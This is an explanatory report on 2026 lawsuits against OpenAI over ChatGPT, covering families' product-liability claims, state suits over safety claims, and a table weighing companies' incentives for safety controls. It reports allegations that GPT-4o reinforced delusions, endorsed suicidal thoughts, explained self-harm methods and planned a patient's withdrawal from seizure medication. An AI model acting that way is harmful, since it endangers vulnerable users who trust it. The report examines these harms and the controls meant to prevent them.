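In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases concern GPT-4o, and the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and explained methods of self-harm. In August the judge approved the team of lawyers who will lead the cases, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports, so the cases were still at an early stage.

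In one case, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains this theory. OpenAI answers that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The court faces the same difficulty as the researchers who code incidents, because the user's act comes last even when an earlier fault made it more likely.

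State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. The main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Oregon sued in November, asking for at least $2 billion. Texas has sued too, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

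Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the eight states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT deals with young people. Their allegations remain unproven. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that OpenAI replies that no system is perfect and points to its parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections.

The families have to show that ChatGPT contributed to a particular injury or death. A state can probably win a misleading advertising claim without proving that, so a win would be weak evidence that the product caused harm. Either kind of case could force OpenAI to disclose internal tests of its safeguards, which might be more informative than the verdict.

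### Which controls a company has reason to adopt

A chatbot company usually gains when people use its product more, but it also wants to avoid lawsuits and scandals. The entries below are inferences from these two motives, not measurements.

| Control | Reasons to adopt it | Reasons to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age estimation | Less legal risk, and adults can keep a freer product | Fewer young users and angry adults |
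| System prompt | Cheap and quick to change | A less flattering chatbot may be less popular |
| Classifiers and routing | Fewer scandals | Computing costs, and false alarms that annoy customers |
| Crisis referral | Cheap, and some laws require it | Few |
| Reminders | Cheap, and easy to show to a regulator | They shorten conversations if they work |
| Limits on use | Less legal risk | A direct loss of use |
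| Review after the fact | Finds abuse before it becomes a scandal | Staff costs, and knowing about a danger may create a duty to act |

Companies' incentives look most favourable for crisis referral and for reminders that few users follow. They are least favourable for limits on use, yet Character.AI adopted such a limit after two children died following conversations with its characters. Lawsuits and bad publicity can therefore outweigh the loss of users, at least once the harm is public.

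A newer case suggests how incentives might affect the choice of rules. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the death of Bowen Wan, 31, whose parents say GPT-4o planned how she could stop her seizure medicine in about 25 days. They point out that OpenAI's rulebook for its models treats protecting copyrighted text as a firm limit but lets users override its guidance on medical advice.

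Commercial motives could explain the difference. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, so refusing all questions about prescriptions would reduce its use far more than refusing to reproduce a novel. But there is also a good medical reason to answer some of them, because the woman on warfarin would otherwise get no warning about ibuprofen. A narrower rule against helping users plan to stop a prescribed medicine without a doctor would have addressed what Wan's parents describe and still allowed that warning.
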